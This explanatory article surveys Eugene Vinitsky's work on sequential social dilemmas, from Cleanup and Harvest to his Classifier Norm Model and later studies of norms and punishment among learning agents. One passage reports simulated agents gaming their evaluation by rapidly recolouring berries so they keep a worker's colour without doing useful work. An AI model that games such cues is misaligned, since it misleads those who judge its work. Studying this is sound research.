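# Eugene Vinitsky on sequential social dilemmas and cooperation among learning agents

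## What is a sequential social dilemma, and how did Vinitsky come to work on them?

A social dilemma is a situation, such as overfishing, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. A sequential social dilemma plays out over many steps in a simulated world, so cooperating takes a course of behaviour rather than a single move. Researchers use these worlds to study how reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, behave when several of them depend on the same resources.

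Eugene Vinitsky, an assistant professor at New York University, studies groups of such agents and applies the results mostly to transport and robotics. According to his university page, *Eugene Vinitsky*, he earned his doctorate in control and reinforcement learning at Berkeley and spent part of those years at DeepMind, the AI lab where researchers did most of the early work on sequential social dilemmas.

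### Greed and fear

The simplest social dilemma has two players with one choice each. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) give a version with coins in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*. Each player holds four coins and either puts them into a common pot or keeps them. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally between the players, whether or not they contributed. Each player ends up with 6 coins if both contribute and 4 if neither does. If only one contributes, the pot grows from 4 to 6 and each player receives 3, which leaves the contributor with 3 and the other player with 7.

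Keeping the coins therefore earns a player one more coin whatever the other does. The player gets 7 instead of 6 if the other contributes, and 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't. Both players keep their coins and each get 4, when they could each have had 6. That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The pot is a public good, something everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it.

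Game theorists call the four payoffs R (both cooperate), P (both defect), S (what a lone cooperator gets) and T (what a lone defector gets). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when it meets these conditions:

- R > P, so that cooperating together beats defecting together.
- R > S, so that cooperating together beats being exploited.
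- 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do as well by taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Greed is the temptation to exploit someone who cooperates, and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited. The coin game has both, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, has only fear, because a player who could count on the other to cooperate would cooperate too. Both "all cooperate" and "all defect" are equilibria in Stag Hunt. Chicken, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, has only greed.

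The two motives correspond roughly to two problems that recur in Vinitsky's research, the free-rider problem and the start-up problem. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) takes both names from the sociologists Marwell and Oliver. The free-rider problem is the temptation to enjoy others' work without contributing. The start-up problem is the difficulty of getting cooperation going when too few others contribute or when their efforts conflict.

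### Cooperation as something agents have to learn

In the coin game, cooperating is a single act, but Leibo and his co-authors argued in 2017 that real dilemmas are seldom like that. People cooperate over time and by degrees, see only part of what is going on, and react to what others seem to be starting to do.

They replaced the matrix with a Markov game, the standard mathematical model of several agents acting step by step in a shared world. At each step, every agent observes part of the world and picks an action. The agents' combined actions, along with some chance, determine the next state of the world and each agent's own reward. An agent's policy, here a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed. Cooperation then becomes a property of policies, since a single action such as a step to the left is neither cooperative nor selfish.

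To test whether a Markov game is a sequential social dilemma, the researchers sort trained policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, play members of the two sets against each other, and enter the average rewards in a payoff matrix as R, P, S and T. The game qualifies if these values meet the conditions above. The sorting involves judgement because cooperativeness comes in degrees. The researchers have to choose a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and set thresholds on it. Policies between the thresholds belong to neither set.

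Their first example was Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth 1 each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no direct reward. The agents learned independently: each improved its own policy for its own reward, without access to the other's policy or reward. After 40 million steps of training, agents often fired at each other where apples grew back slowly, but mostly collected apples where they were plentiful. Longer removals also led to more firing.

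A second game, Wolfpack, rewarded two hunters more if they were close together when one caught the prey. Like Gathering, it could produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to what is hard to learn in each game, because hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. This seems to me the best argument for the whole approach, since a payoff matrix can't represent how hard a behaviour is to learn. The networks were tiny (two hidden layers of 32 units), so I would give more weight to the direction of the effect than to its size.

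### Cleanup and Harvest

The five-player games that Vinitsky later reproduced come from a 2018 DeepMind paper by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in a field. The field is fed by a river some distance away, where waste builds up. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that level, so no agent can eat until one leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward. The clean river is a public good, and the selfish strategy is to wait near the apple trees while others clean.

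The apples in Harvest are a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys. According to the appendix of *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, the chance that an apple grows back is 5% with three or more apples close by, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. If the agents strip a patch bare, it therefore stays bare until the episode ends. Cooperating in Harvest means leaving apples unpicked. In both games, an agent can also fine another with a beam, which lowers its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50.

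A two-by-two matrix cannot represent five players, so Hughes and his co-authors used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Its horizontal axis gives the number of *other* players who cooperate. One curve shows what the remaining player earns by cooperating, and a second shows what that player earns by defecting. A higher defection curve at the left, where few others cooperate, indicates fear, and a higher one at the right, where many do, indicates greed. The game is a dilemma if a player earns more by defecting at either end, but everyone earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.

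In Cleanup, the defection curve starts at zero, because no apples grow if no one cleans, and rises as more of the other agents clean. In Harvest, a defector keeps picking in sparse patches that the others leave alone, and it gains more from this when more of them hold back. In both games, a single agent almost always does better by defecting, but each additional defector lowers everyone's reward.

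These games are too complex for anyone to work out such curves by hand, so the researchers trained policies and changed the environment to force agents to cooperate or defect. They removed some agents' ability to clean in Cleanup and stopped some agents from picking in sparse areas in Harvest. The diagrams are good evidence that these policies face a dilemma, but they do not rule out a cleverer policy that escapes it.

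### Why independent learners fail, and one early remedy

Ordinary independent learners did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons. The agents have to find a workable pattern as a group, even though no single agent gains by moving first. They also have to connect an apple eaten now with a shortage hundreds of steps later, and learning algorithms are poor at linking causes to such distant effects. Du, Leibo and colleagues describe a further difficulty in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (2023), which is that all the agents are learning at once. When one agent's policy improves, it changes the environment the others have been adapting to.

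Vinitsky and colleagues write that learners who share no information usually cannot resolve social dilemmas "unless special environmental circumstances prevail". One such circumstance is a version of Harvest in which the beam temporarily removes its target instead of fining it. *Gossip Agents* (2026) recounts earlier work in which agents in this version eventually learn to remove their rivals. The apples then recover because fewer agents are left to pick them, so plentiful apples are weak evidence that the agents are showing restraint.

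One could simply reward every agent for the group's total. But an agent that earns from the others' work may learn to do nothing, and outside a laboratory no one may be in a position to add up everybody's rewards. Hughes and his co-authors instead borrowed an idea from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, inequity aversion, in which people dislike unequal outcomes in either direction. Each agent learns from an adjusted reward:

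adjusted reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

The α term, a crude model of envy, penalizes an agent for how far the other players are ahead of it, averaged over all of them, with anyone not ahead counted as zero. The β term, a crude model of guilt, does the same for how far the others are behind. Because agents collect apples at different times, they compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At those values, trailing every other player by one point reduces an agent's reward by 5, and leading every other player by one point reduces it by 0.05.

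Guilt worked in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents began cleaning steadily and the collective return (the total reward of all agents) was high. Envy did not help there, but it worked in Harvest, where a single envious agent could fine over-pickers often enough to keep the apples growing. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, which supports their view that the signal works as an early warning of harm.

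The remedy had drawbacks. In Harvest, fines used up a large part of what the group gained, and guilty agents were easy to exploit unless nearly all the agents were guilty. Every agent also had to see every other agent's rewards, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but much harder among, say, cars from competing companies.

### The open copy

Vinitsky mostly worked on cars at Berkeley. The show notes to the 2021 TalkRL podcast episode *Eugene Vinitsky of UC Berkeley on social norms and sanctions* list papers of his on using self-driving vehicles to relieve bottlenecks and improve the flow of mixed traffic. Roads pose much the same problem as Harvest, since each driver wants to arrive quickly and all of them sit in the resulting jam.

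In 2018, researchers outside DeepMind had difficulty studying Cleanup or Harvest because the company had not released its environments. Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques, another researcher working on social behaviour among learning agents, rebuilt them. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 30 November 2018 in its entry *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*. Joel Leibo, Antonio García Castañeda and Edward Hughes, who had co-written the inequity aversion paper, helped with the reproduction. Hughes later joined Vinitsky on a project with a Google DeepMind grant, which NYU Tandon announced on its page *Eugene Vinitsky*.

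The repository contained both games, tests that also documented the less obvious rules, and scripts for training agents with common software libraries. Later contributors extended it, and it came to include an option for inequity-averse agents with the published values of 5 and 0.05. Its page shows learning curves for PPO, a standard training algorithm, with untuned settings. According to the page, A3C, the algorithm behind the 2018 results, "remains untested". Vinitsky and Jaques had therefore reproduced the games, with help from people who knew the originals, but had not confirmed DeepMind's findings in them.

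Other researchers found the games useful. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), a study of how cooperation emerges, built its method on the repository's code and ran its agents in both Cleanup and Harvest. According to SourcePulse's *sequential_social_dilemma_games*, the repository has about 400 stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub use to bookmark projects.

The maintainers now label it deprecated and strongly recommend Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021. They describe their own environments as an attempt to reproduce an earlier, closed version of that suite. Melting Pot includes Cleanup and several forms of Harvest, but success there depends on how well agents do with strangers. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) let agents train in a game without limit and then test them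 in it with agents they never met in training. The trained agents are a minority in some tests, where they have to fit in with the majority's habits, and the majority in others, where they have to cope with a few outsiders. Agents trained to maximise the group's reward often did worse with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own. The older environments measured only how agents scored with familiar partners, and high scores there can hide this weakness.

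The two games have remained in use longer than the code. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) extends both with hidden rules that change from one episode to the next, so agents have to work out the rules while they interact with each other.

Vinitsky's own contribution to solving the dilemmas was a June 2021 paper written with five of Melting Pot's authors, a month before DeepMind announced that suite. The paper's agent, the Classifier Norm Model, learns from who punishes whom and does not need to see anyone else's reward.

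## How can agents learn a social norm by watching who punishes whom?

In the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), which Vinitsky and colleagues also published in a journal in 2023, an agent learns from a shared record of punishments to predict which behaviour the group punishes. It earns a small internal reward for punishing in line with that prediction. When a whole group does this, a habit of punishing that began by accident can become a social norm, a pattern of approval and disapproval that the group shares and upholds through sanctions.

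Much research on groups of learning agents relies instead on central training, in which researchers train all the agents together, often with one network that takes in every agent's observations, before letting each agent act on its own. The agents can share everything, but only during training, so they have to go back to the simulator to learn more. Methods such as inequity aversion let agents keep learning while they interact, but each agent needs constant access to the others' rewards. A few methods need access to the others' policies. CNM agents also learn while they interact, but their rewards and policies stay private and only the sanctions are public.

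### What the agents can see

Vinitsky and colleagues add a definition of sanctioning to an ordinary Markov game. A *sanctioning opportunity* exists whenever one agent could punish another. In the experiments, agents punish with a short-range beam, a "zap", so an opportunity exists whenever another agent is in range. The agent's next action counts as a *disapproval event* if it zaps the other agent and as an *approval event* if it does anything else.

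These definitions don't depend on an agent's motives. Zapping a rival to reach a berry first counts as disapproval, and leaving a free-rider alone because the agent is busy eating counts as approval. Approval events can easily outnumber disapproval events, because an agent produces an approval event at every step it spends near another agent without firing.

All the agents know from the start which actions count as sanctions, but not which behaviour will attract them. After every step, each agent receives a list with one entry for each opportunity in the step before:

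(i, j, c, z)

Here, i is the agent that had the chance to punish, j is the agent it could have punished, c is the context, and z is 1 if i zapped j and 0 if it did not. A game with this shared list is a *Markov game with public sanctions*. The paper compares the list to gossip, through which a whole community quickly learns who has misbehaved, or to a database that every self-driving car can read and write.

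In principle, the context is everything that agent i has observed and done so far, but in the experiments it is only the image that i currently sees. One image is enough because agents in both test games take on a colour that shows what work they last did, and tend to turn grey if they eat without working. The paper's analogy is disapproving of a child with chocolate all over its face without having seen the child steal the cookie.

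Because c is agent i's own view, the list includes what agents see as well as who punished whom, and agents share it whenever they come within range of each other. That is harmless in a simulation, but cars that did the same would pool their camera footage, and their owners would lose some of the privacy that hidden rewards were supposed to protect.

### Predicting what the group punishes

Each agent has its own classifier, a neural network that takes a context c and outputs a number between 0 and 1, written Ψ(c). A higher number means the group is more likely to punish in that context. Something counts as a transgression only if the group has punished similar behaviour before. The researchers do not label any behaviour as right or wrong.

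The researchers train the classifier with the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit what happened:

loss = average over all opportunities of [ −z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

Only one of the two terms counts for each entry. If the agent fired (z = 1), an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. If the agent did not fire (z = 0), the two losses are swapped. Training gradually adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

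The formula uses c and z but not i or j, so the classifier has no direct way to learn that one agent's disapproval matters more than another's. An agent that zaps constantly also supplies more examples of punishment than one that rarely does. A learning agent could therefore mistake the habit of a few active punishers for the group's view.

The paper's appendix gives a version of the loss that differs in one important way. From each batch of experience, the researchers draw 32 zaps and 1,024 passed-up chances at random, and they average the two sets separately:

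loss = −(average of log Ψ(c) over the zaps) − (average of log(1 − Ψ(c)) over the passed-up chances)

The appendix omits the minus signs, evidently by mistake. With this version, the 32 zaps together carry as much weight as the 1,024 passed-up chances.

### Rewarding agents for punishing like the group

The classifier affects behaviour through a pseudoreward, an extra reward inside the agent that shapes its learning and does not count in the results. The agent receives:

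- +α if it zaps another agent and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- −β if it zaps another agent and Ψ(c) is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not zap

The agent learns to maximize the sum of its ordinary rewards and pseudorewards, with later ones counting for less. In a game about growing berries, the pseudorewards were a reward (α) of 0.2 and a penalty (β) of 0.4, while a berry was worth 1 or 2. In a variant of Cleanup, α was 1 and β was 2, while an apple was worth 1. The researchers chose these values after trying a few pairs, all with a penalty twice the reward.

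The pseudoreward gives agents a reason to punish. Agents are tempted to leave punishing to others, as they are with cleaning, because punishing takes time they could spend eating and everyone benefits if others behave better. But an agent incurs no penalty for passing up a chance to punish, even when Ψ(c) is high.

The agent also gets no direct reward for obeying the norm. It has to learn to comply from being zapped. Each zap freezes it for 25 steps, and a second zap soon after the first takes away 10 points and removes it from the game for a while.

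The prediction also goes into the policy as an extra input, which is 1 if Ψ(c) is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With this input, the policy does not have to work out from the image which zaps will earn the pseudoreward. The classifier and the policy are otherwise separate networks, and the researchers prevent the policy's training from altering the classifier. If it could, an agent might learn to adjust its predictions to suit the zaps it already benefits from.

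After a fixed number of steps, the researchers froze the classifier by setting its learning rate to zero. Once a norm has stopped agents from free-riding, nobody punishes free-riding any more, and without new examples the network may lose what it learned about it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To choose when to freeze the classifier, they ran agents without a freeze and noted when its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on zaps and its accuracy on passed-up chances to zap) rose above 0.9. They froze it after 50 million steps in the Cleanup variant and, according to the appendix, after 100 million in the berry game.

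Agents can still change how they act after the freeze, but their classifiers can no longer adapt to a change in the norm. This is somewhat at odds with the paper's introduction, which says autonomous agents have the advantage of being able to learn throughout their lives without a separate training phase.

### How a chance pattern becomes a norm

In an invented example, half of all opportunities to zap involve grey agents, which have recently eaten without working, and half involve red agents, which have recently done one kind of work. Early in training, more or less by accident, agents take 10% of their opportunities to zap grey agents and 4% of their opportunities to zap red ones.

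In 1,000 opportunities, grey agents then receive 50 zaps and escape 450 times, while red agents receive 20 zaps and escape 480 times. Training gives the 70 zaps the same total weight as the 930 escapes. Grey agents account for 0.71 of the zaps and 0.48 of the escapes, so a well-trained classifier outputs 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.48), or about 0.60, for grey.

| | Grey targets | Red targets |
|---|---|---|
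| Zaps per 100 opportunities | 10 | 4 |
| Share of all zaps | 71% | 29% |
| Share of all passed-up chances | 48% | 52% |
| Classifier output | about 0.60 | about 0.36 |
| Pseudoreward for a zap (α = 0.2, β = 0.4) | +0.2 | −0.4 |

Agents now gain 0.2 for zapping a grey agent and lose 0.4 for zapping a red one, even though they had been leaving grey agents alone nine times out of ten. The threshold of 0.5 therefore classes anything punished more often than the 7% average as disapproved, even if it usually goes unpunished.

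A classifier trained on the loss in the main text would instead output about 0.10 for grey and 0.04 for red. Both are below 0.5, so every zap would incur a penalty of 0.4, and the pseudoreward would discourage punishment altogether. The equal weighting is described in only a few lines of an appendix, but the method could hardly work without it as long as zaps are rare.

The size of the initial gap matters little. If agents zapped grey targets 10% of the time and red targets 9%, a perfect classifier would output 0.51 and 0.49, and the pseudorewards would be the same as before. A real network could easily miss such a small difference, but any difference it does detect produces the full incentive, which amplifies a weak tendency.

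Suppose the agents respond by zapping grey targets 30% of the time and red targets 1%. The classifier's outputs move to about 0.70 and 0.05, which makes the pattern easier to learn. Agents also have more reason to avoid being grey, because turning red now lowers their risk of a zap by 29 percentage points at each opportunity, up from 6. Agents that learn to avoid zaps will spend more time working, even though the work earns them nothing.

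Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect. It reduces free-riding if the agents zap those who don't work. It can also solve the start-up problem if they zap those whose work conflicts with what most of the group is doing.

This arithmetic does not favour useful norms. If agents had started by zapping red targets 10% of the time and grey targets 4%, the same steps would have led to a norm against working. The paper does not fully explain how a group comes to select one norm over another. Early zaps may come from competition over food. Agents that have just eaten are likely to be both grey and close to the food, so others would zap free-riders more often from the start. In that case, the design of the games would partly explain why the useful norm emerged.

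### Where the ideas came from

The idea of a norm as a classifier comes from work on law and political science. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe social norms as a community's shared evaluations of behaviour as good or bad. They borrowed the language of classification from machine learning, with the spam filter as their example. In their model, a seller honours contracts only if two buyers would both boycott it for a breach, but the buyers disagree about what counts as one. They need a public scheme that classifies the seller's conduct for both of them, which an institution such as a court supplies. CNM agents have no court, so each estimates the scheme from the record of sanctions. A buyer joins a boycott only if the scheme protects enough of what that buyer cares about, whereas the pseudoreward gives a CNM agent an incentive to enforce any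 norm, even one that harms the agent.

The learned classifier replaces a hand-made one from a study of "silly rules", arbitrary norms such as a taboo on harmless food. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) decided in advance which berries were taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour. Agents gained 15 points for zapping a marked agent and lost 20 for zapping an unmarked one. They learned to punish before they learned to comply, and adding a silly rule gave them more practice at punishing, which helped them learn to avoid a poisonous berry. CNM keeps the incentive to punish offenders but lets the group settle what counts as an offence. The researchers still chose the colours, so they had sorted behaviour into visible categories before any agent began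 to learn.

### Explicit rules and language models

A classifier that sees one image at a time cannot easily represent a rule about timing, such as a duty to clean the river within 20 steps of finding it dirty. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) gave their agents explicit candidate rules of this kind. Each agent assumes that the others share some set of norms, and it raises the probability of a rule when that rule would better explain the others' actions. Agents can therefore learn from obedience as well as from punishment. For example, an agent that keeps walking past apples on someone else's land is giving up a reward, which suggests that a norm forbids taking them.

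Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say this takes orders of magnitude less experience than methods like CNM. The comparison is not quite fair, because their agents observe the whole world and start with a reasonably accurate model of how it works and a vocabulary for expressing the rules. CNM agents start from pixels and have to learn even how to move around.

Language models start with far more knowledge, but they have trouble learning from seeing others punished. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol into simulated places such as a café, where a hidden, arbitrary rule might determine which door agents had to leave by. A red X appeared on any agent that broke the rule. After 200 steps, the model had to complete new tasks without any violations, and the best model succeeded in 55.3% of them.

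The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned but learned little from seeing other agents sanctioned, and further training barely improved this. They had much less time to learn than CNM agents, which train for many millions of steps. But their evidence was cleaner, because every red X marked a real violation, while CNM agents have to infer the norm from zaps that may have been over a berry rather than a violation.

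## Did the norm-learning agents cooperate, and where did they fail?

In both of Vinitsky and colleagues' test games, groups of CNM agents earned more on average than groups of ordinary independent learners. But some groups settled on a norm that suited none of their members. The gain also faded if the classifiers never stopped learning, though the researchers checked this in only one game.

### Agreeing on a colour

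In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field with 384 berry sites, each of which grows red, green or blue berries. An agent can replant a site in another colour by firing a coloured beam at it. Eight of the agents get a reward of 2 for eating a red berry and 1 for a green or blue one. The other eight get 2 for a green berry and 1 for a red or blue one.

At every step, an empty site grows a berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of sites of its colour. Berries therefore grow fastest when they are all the same colour. If r, g and b are the numbers of red, green and blue sites, the field produces about

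berries per step = 0.0000025 × (r² + g² + b²)

This ignores some delays. Nothing grows at a site for 10 steps after an agent eats its berry, or while an agent is standing there. The table's last column assumes that the agents eat every berry and that both halves of the group eat the same mix.

| Berry sites | Berries per step | Group's reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 128 of each colour | 0.12 | 0.16 |
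| 192 red, 96 green, 96 blue | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 384 blue | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 384 red, or 384 green | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The squared terms in the formula make it hard for the group to start moving away from an even split. At that point, replanting one green site as red adds 0.000005 berries per step for the whole group, or one extra berry every 200,000 steps. If another agent replants a red site as green, that gain is canceled.

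Replanting becomes more useful as one colour takes over, so the game has a start-up problem early on. Later it has a free-rider problem, because the agent that replants shares the extra berries with 15 others. With 300 red sites and 42 of each other colour, turning one more site red adds a berry about every 770 steps, but the agent's own gain is only about one berry every 12,000 steps, so it would usually do better to spend the time eating.

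### Agreeing on what to clean

Clean Up with Startup Problem is a variant of Cleanup in which the river contains two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the larger the difference between the amounts of each kind, and do not grow at all if the agents clean both equally. The agents have to agree on which kind to clean, and some of them have to leave the apples to clean it.

The formula in the appendix contradicts this description of the rule, which comes from the main text. As printed, the formula gives each site a chance of almost exactly 0.05 of growing an apple at every step, however much the agents clean. This is probably a misprint, because the formula multiplies by 0.25, and dividing by it inside the bracket instead would produce the behaviour the text describes.

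### What the groups achieved

The researchers compared CNM with baseline agents that used the same learning algorithm, A3C, without the pseudoreward. They ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up with Startup Problem 10 times, with a different random seed each time.

CNM groups had a higher average collective return in both games. The return subtracts the points agents lose when zapped, so the extra food more than made up for those losses. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, the agents managed to favour one kind of pollution over the other. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour averaged more than 50% of the berries in the second half of an episode.

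As the table shows, a 50% share for one colour adds little to the harvest if the other two colours split the rest. Most of the gain probably came from groups where one colour took a much larger share, and some groups did end up with a field of nearly one colour.

The CNM agents' improvement must have come from how they used their zaps, rather than from fighting less. They lose pseudoreward for many of their zaps, which could have reduced fighting. But the researchers found that CNM groups zapped about as often as baseline groups in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up with Startup Problem.

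To see whom the agents punished, the researchers calculated how likely an agent of each colour was to be zapped in Allelopathic Harvest. They compared agents that had last planted the dominant colour with grey agents, which are usually free-riding, and with agents that had planted the second most common colour. They report that CNM increased the penalty both for free-riding and for planting the second colour, which gave agents a reason to work and to plant the same colour as the others.

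This is good evidence that the agents punished deviation, but weaker evidence that they had reached an equilibrium. The researchers inferred stability from planting patterns, which changed little after the first 100 million steps, although one group later fell back into complete free-riding. A stricter test would retrain one member of a trained group while holding the others fixed, to see whether it could earn more reward by deviating.

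The classifiers also kept predicting zaps fairly accurately after they were frozen, which the authors take as a sign that the norm had not drifted much. This accuracy is partly to be expected, since the agents still earned pseudoreward for zapping in line with the frozen classifier.

### Groups that chose blue

Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue berries. This can occur if agents happen to plant a lot of blue early in training while zapping free-riders. The bandwagon effect then strengthens both habits.

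By the arithmetic in the table, an all-blue field earns the group more than twice as much as an even mix but a third less than an all-red field. Switching from blue to red would double the reward per berry for the eight agents that prefer red and leave it at 1 for the others. But an agent that starts planting red in a blue group risks being zapped, and its first few red sites grow almost no berries.

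The pseudoreward gives agents no incentive to switch to a norm with higher returns, so returns varied widely between runs. The paper's charts show each run as a thin line around the average but omit standard deviations, so it is hard to judge how reliably a new group would benefit. Late in training, groups with mostly blue fields did drift slightly, which the authors think may be because no agent prefers blue.

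### Changing parts of the agent

The researchers also tested three changes to the agent, running each one ten times. They did this only in Clean Up with Startup Problem, which runs faster because it has fewer agents.

When the authors never froze the classifiers, collective return rose sharply and then fell quickly. They could not establish why, but they suggest two explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, which the freeze was meant to prevent and which would let free-riding return. The other is that agents may keep firing some random zaps as they explore. Once most agents are working, these zaps mostly hit workers, and the classifiers may learn that the group punishes work.

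The stray-zap explanation is plausible because the classifier's training gives equal weight to zaps and passed-up chances to zap. If nearly every agent is a worker and the remaining zaps are random, both involve the same kinds of targets. The classifier can then do no better than output 0.5 for all of them, which is the threshold at which a zap earns the pseudoreward. Agents could then be rewarded for zapping workers because of small random differences.

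In another test, each agent learned only from the sanctions it had observed itself. These groups did better than the baseline but not as well as groups with a public record. The authors suggest this was because each classifier had far fewer examples to learn from, which made the norm noisier. This may be the most encouraging of the three results for practical use, because the agents do not have to pool what they see.

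Finally, the researchers set both the reward for an approved zap and the penalty for a disapproved one to 0.9, instead of 1 and 2. An apple is worth 1, so an agent could now profit from a disapproved zap if it gained an extra apple as a result. Collective return fell slightly but stayed above the baseline. The test covered only one new setting, which changed both the ratio and the size of the pseudorewards.

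The classifier provides both the pseudoreward and an extra input to the policy. None of the tests separated the two, so the results do not show how much each contributes.

### How much the games helped

The agents were helped a great deal by colours that show each agent's recent work. Free-riders turn grey, a visible cue that usually has no equivalent outside a simulation. The authors acknowledge that their classifier can only learn norms about behaviour that leaves a visible cue, and they suggest using short video clips to widen the range.

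The researchers also had to adjust the colours. In Allelopathic Harvest, once a group succeeds in planting one colour, its members have little left to replant, so they would eat, turn grey and look like free-riders. The agents learned to avoid this by rapidly recolouring berries, which kept the agents the right colour but did no good.

To stop this, the researchers made the chance of turning grey after eating a berry equal to 1 minus the dominant colour's share of the field. An agent turns grey two times in three if the field is evenly split among three colours, but only one time in ten if it is 90% red. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, an agent can eat 20 apples before it turns grey. These rules are sensible, but they mean the researchers decided how much eating counts as free-riding and left the agents to decide only whether to punish it.

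The episode also shows that agents will work on their appearance if the group judges them by it. The same could happen with any cue that is easier to produce than the work it is supposed to indicate.

The tuning was light, but only the CNM agents could benefit from it. The researchers tried two freeze points in Clean Up with Startup Problem, one in Allelopathic Harvest, and a few sizes of pseudoreward, but left the A3C settings as they were in earlier work. To choose a freeze point, they also needed a trial run without a freeze, which deployed agents would not get.

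A3C was the only baseline. Inequity-averse agents would have been an obvious second, since they had already done well in the original Cleanup. They need to see each other's rewards, so they would not have been direct competitors, but they would have shown how much worse a group does when rewards are private. The CNM agents also played only with the agents they had trained with, even though both games run in Melting Pot, which was built to test agents with strangers. It therefore remains unclear how a CNM agent would cope in a group with a different norm.

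Vinitsky and colleagues write that in some games CNM might produce only harmful or "deeply unfair" norms. They consider this an advantage for modeling human societies, where bad norms are common, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use CNM to run a system. They also point out that enforcing a norm takes effort that agents could spend on something else, and that the benefit may not always be worth the effort.

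### What later studies found

Later research is relevant to several of these weaknesses, though mostly indirectly. Four of the studies below (Dasgupta and Musolesi; Altmann and colleagues; Woodgate and colleagues; Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan) cite CNM but do not test it.

CNM rewards agents for punishing, and there is some evidence that learning agents need such a reward. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), groups of five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, agents could give up 10 points to take 3 from another agent. In a version where punishing a defector earned 7 points back, for a net loss of 3, the agents never learned to punish defectors or to cooperate, even when they could choose partners by reputation. Cooperation emerged under every arrangement tested when they got 12 points back,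 for a net gain of 2.

Groups cooperated most, and learned to do so fastest, when both the players in a game and outsiders could punish. But these groups earned the least, because agents kept punishing some cooperators and had twice as many chances to do it. Vinitsky and colleagues had warned about this kind of loss from enforcement. Groups earned the most when only the two players could punish each other, although they cooperated slightly less. The agents in this study had an easier task than CNM agents, because the researchers had decided in advance that punishing defectors was just.

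Agents might lose less to punishment by punishing more selectively. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) designed agents that adjust how often they punish and match the punishment to the severity of the defection. A CNM agent, by contrast, can choose whether to zap but not how hard. The adaptive agents outperformed existing methods across several sequential social dilemmas. Mild punishment may have drawbacks, though. In the simulated societies of *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), stronger punishment generally made a shared resource last longer when the resource regrew at a moderate rate.

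CNM's fixed pseudorewards could also cause problems if the value of food changed. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) scaled or shifted all rewards during training while leaving the dilemma the same. Agents trained with MATE, a method in which they exchange tokens of a fixed value, cooperated much less in nearly every such test and sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives. CNM may have the same weakness, since a penalty of 2 would hardly stop an agent from zapping a rival to reach an apple that was suddenly worth 10 instead of 1.

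Altmann and colleagues propose an alternative, DRIVE, in which neighbouring agents compare their rewards and adjust them by the difference. In a prisoner's dilemma, this in effect swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim, so an agent no longer gains by defecting, whatever the scale of the rewards. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating through most of the changes and recovered quickly when cooperation dipped. However, they have to reveal their true rewards to their neighbours, and a false report can penalize an agent that did nothing wrong.

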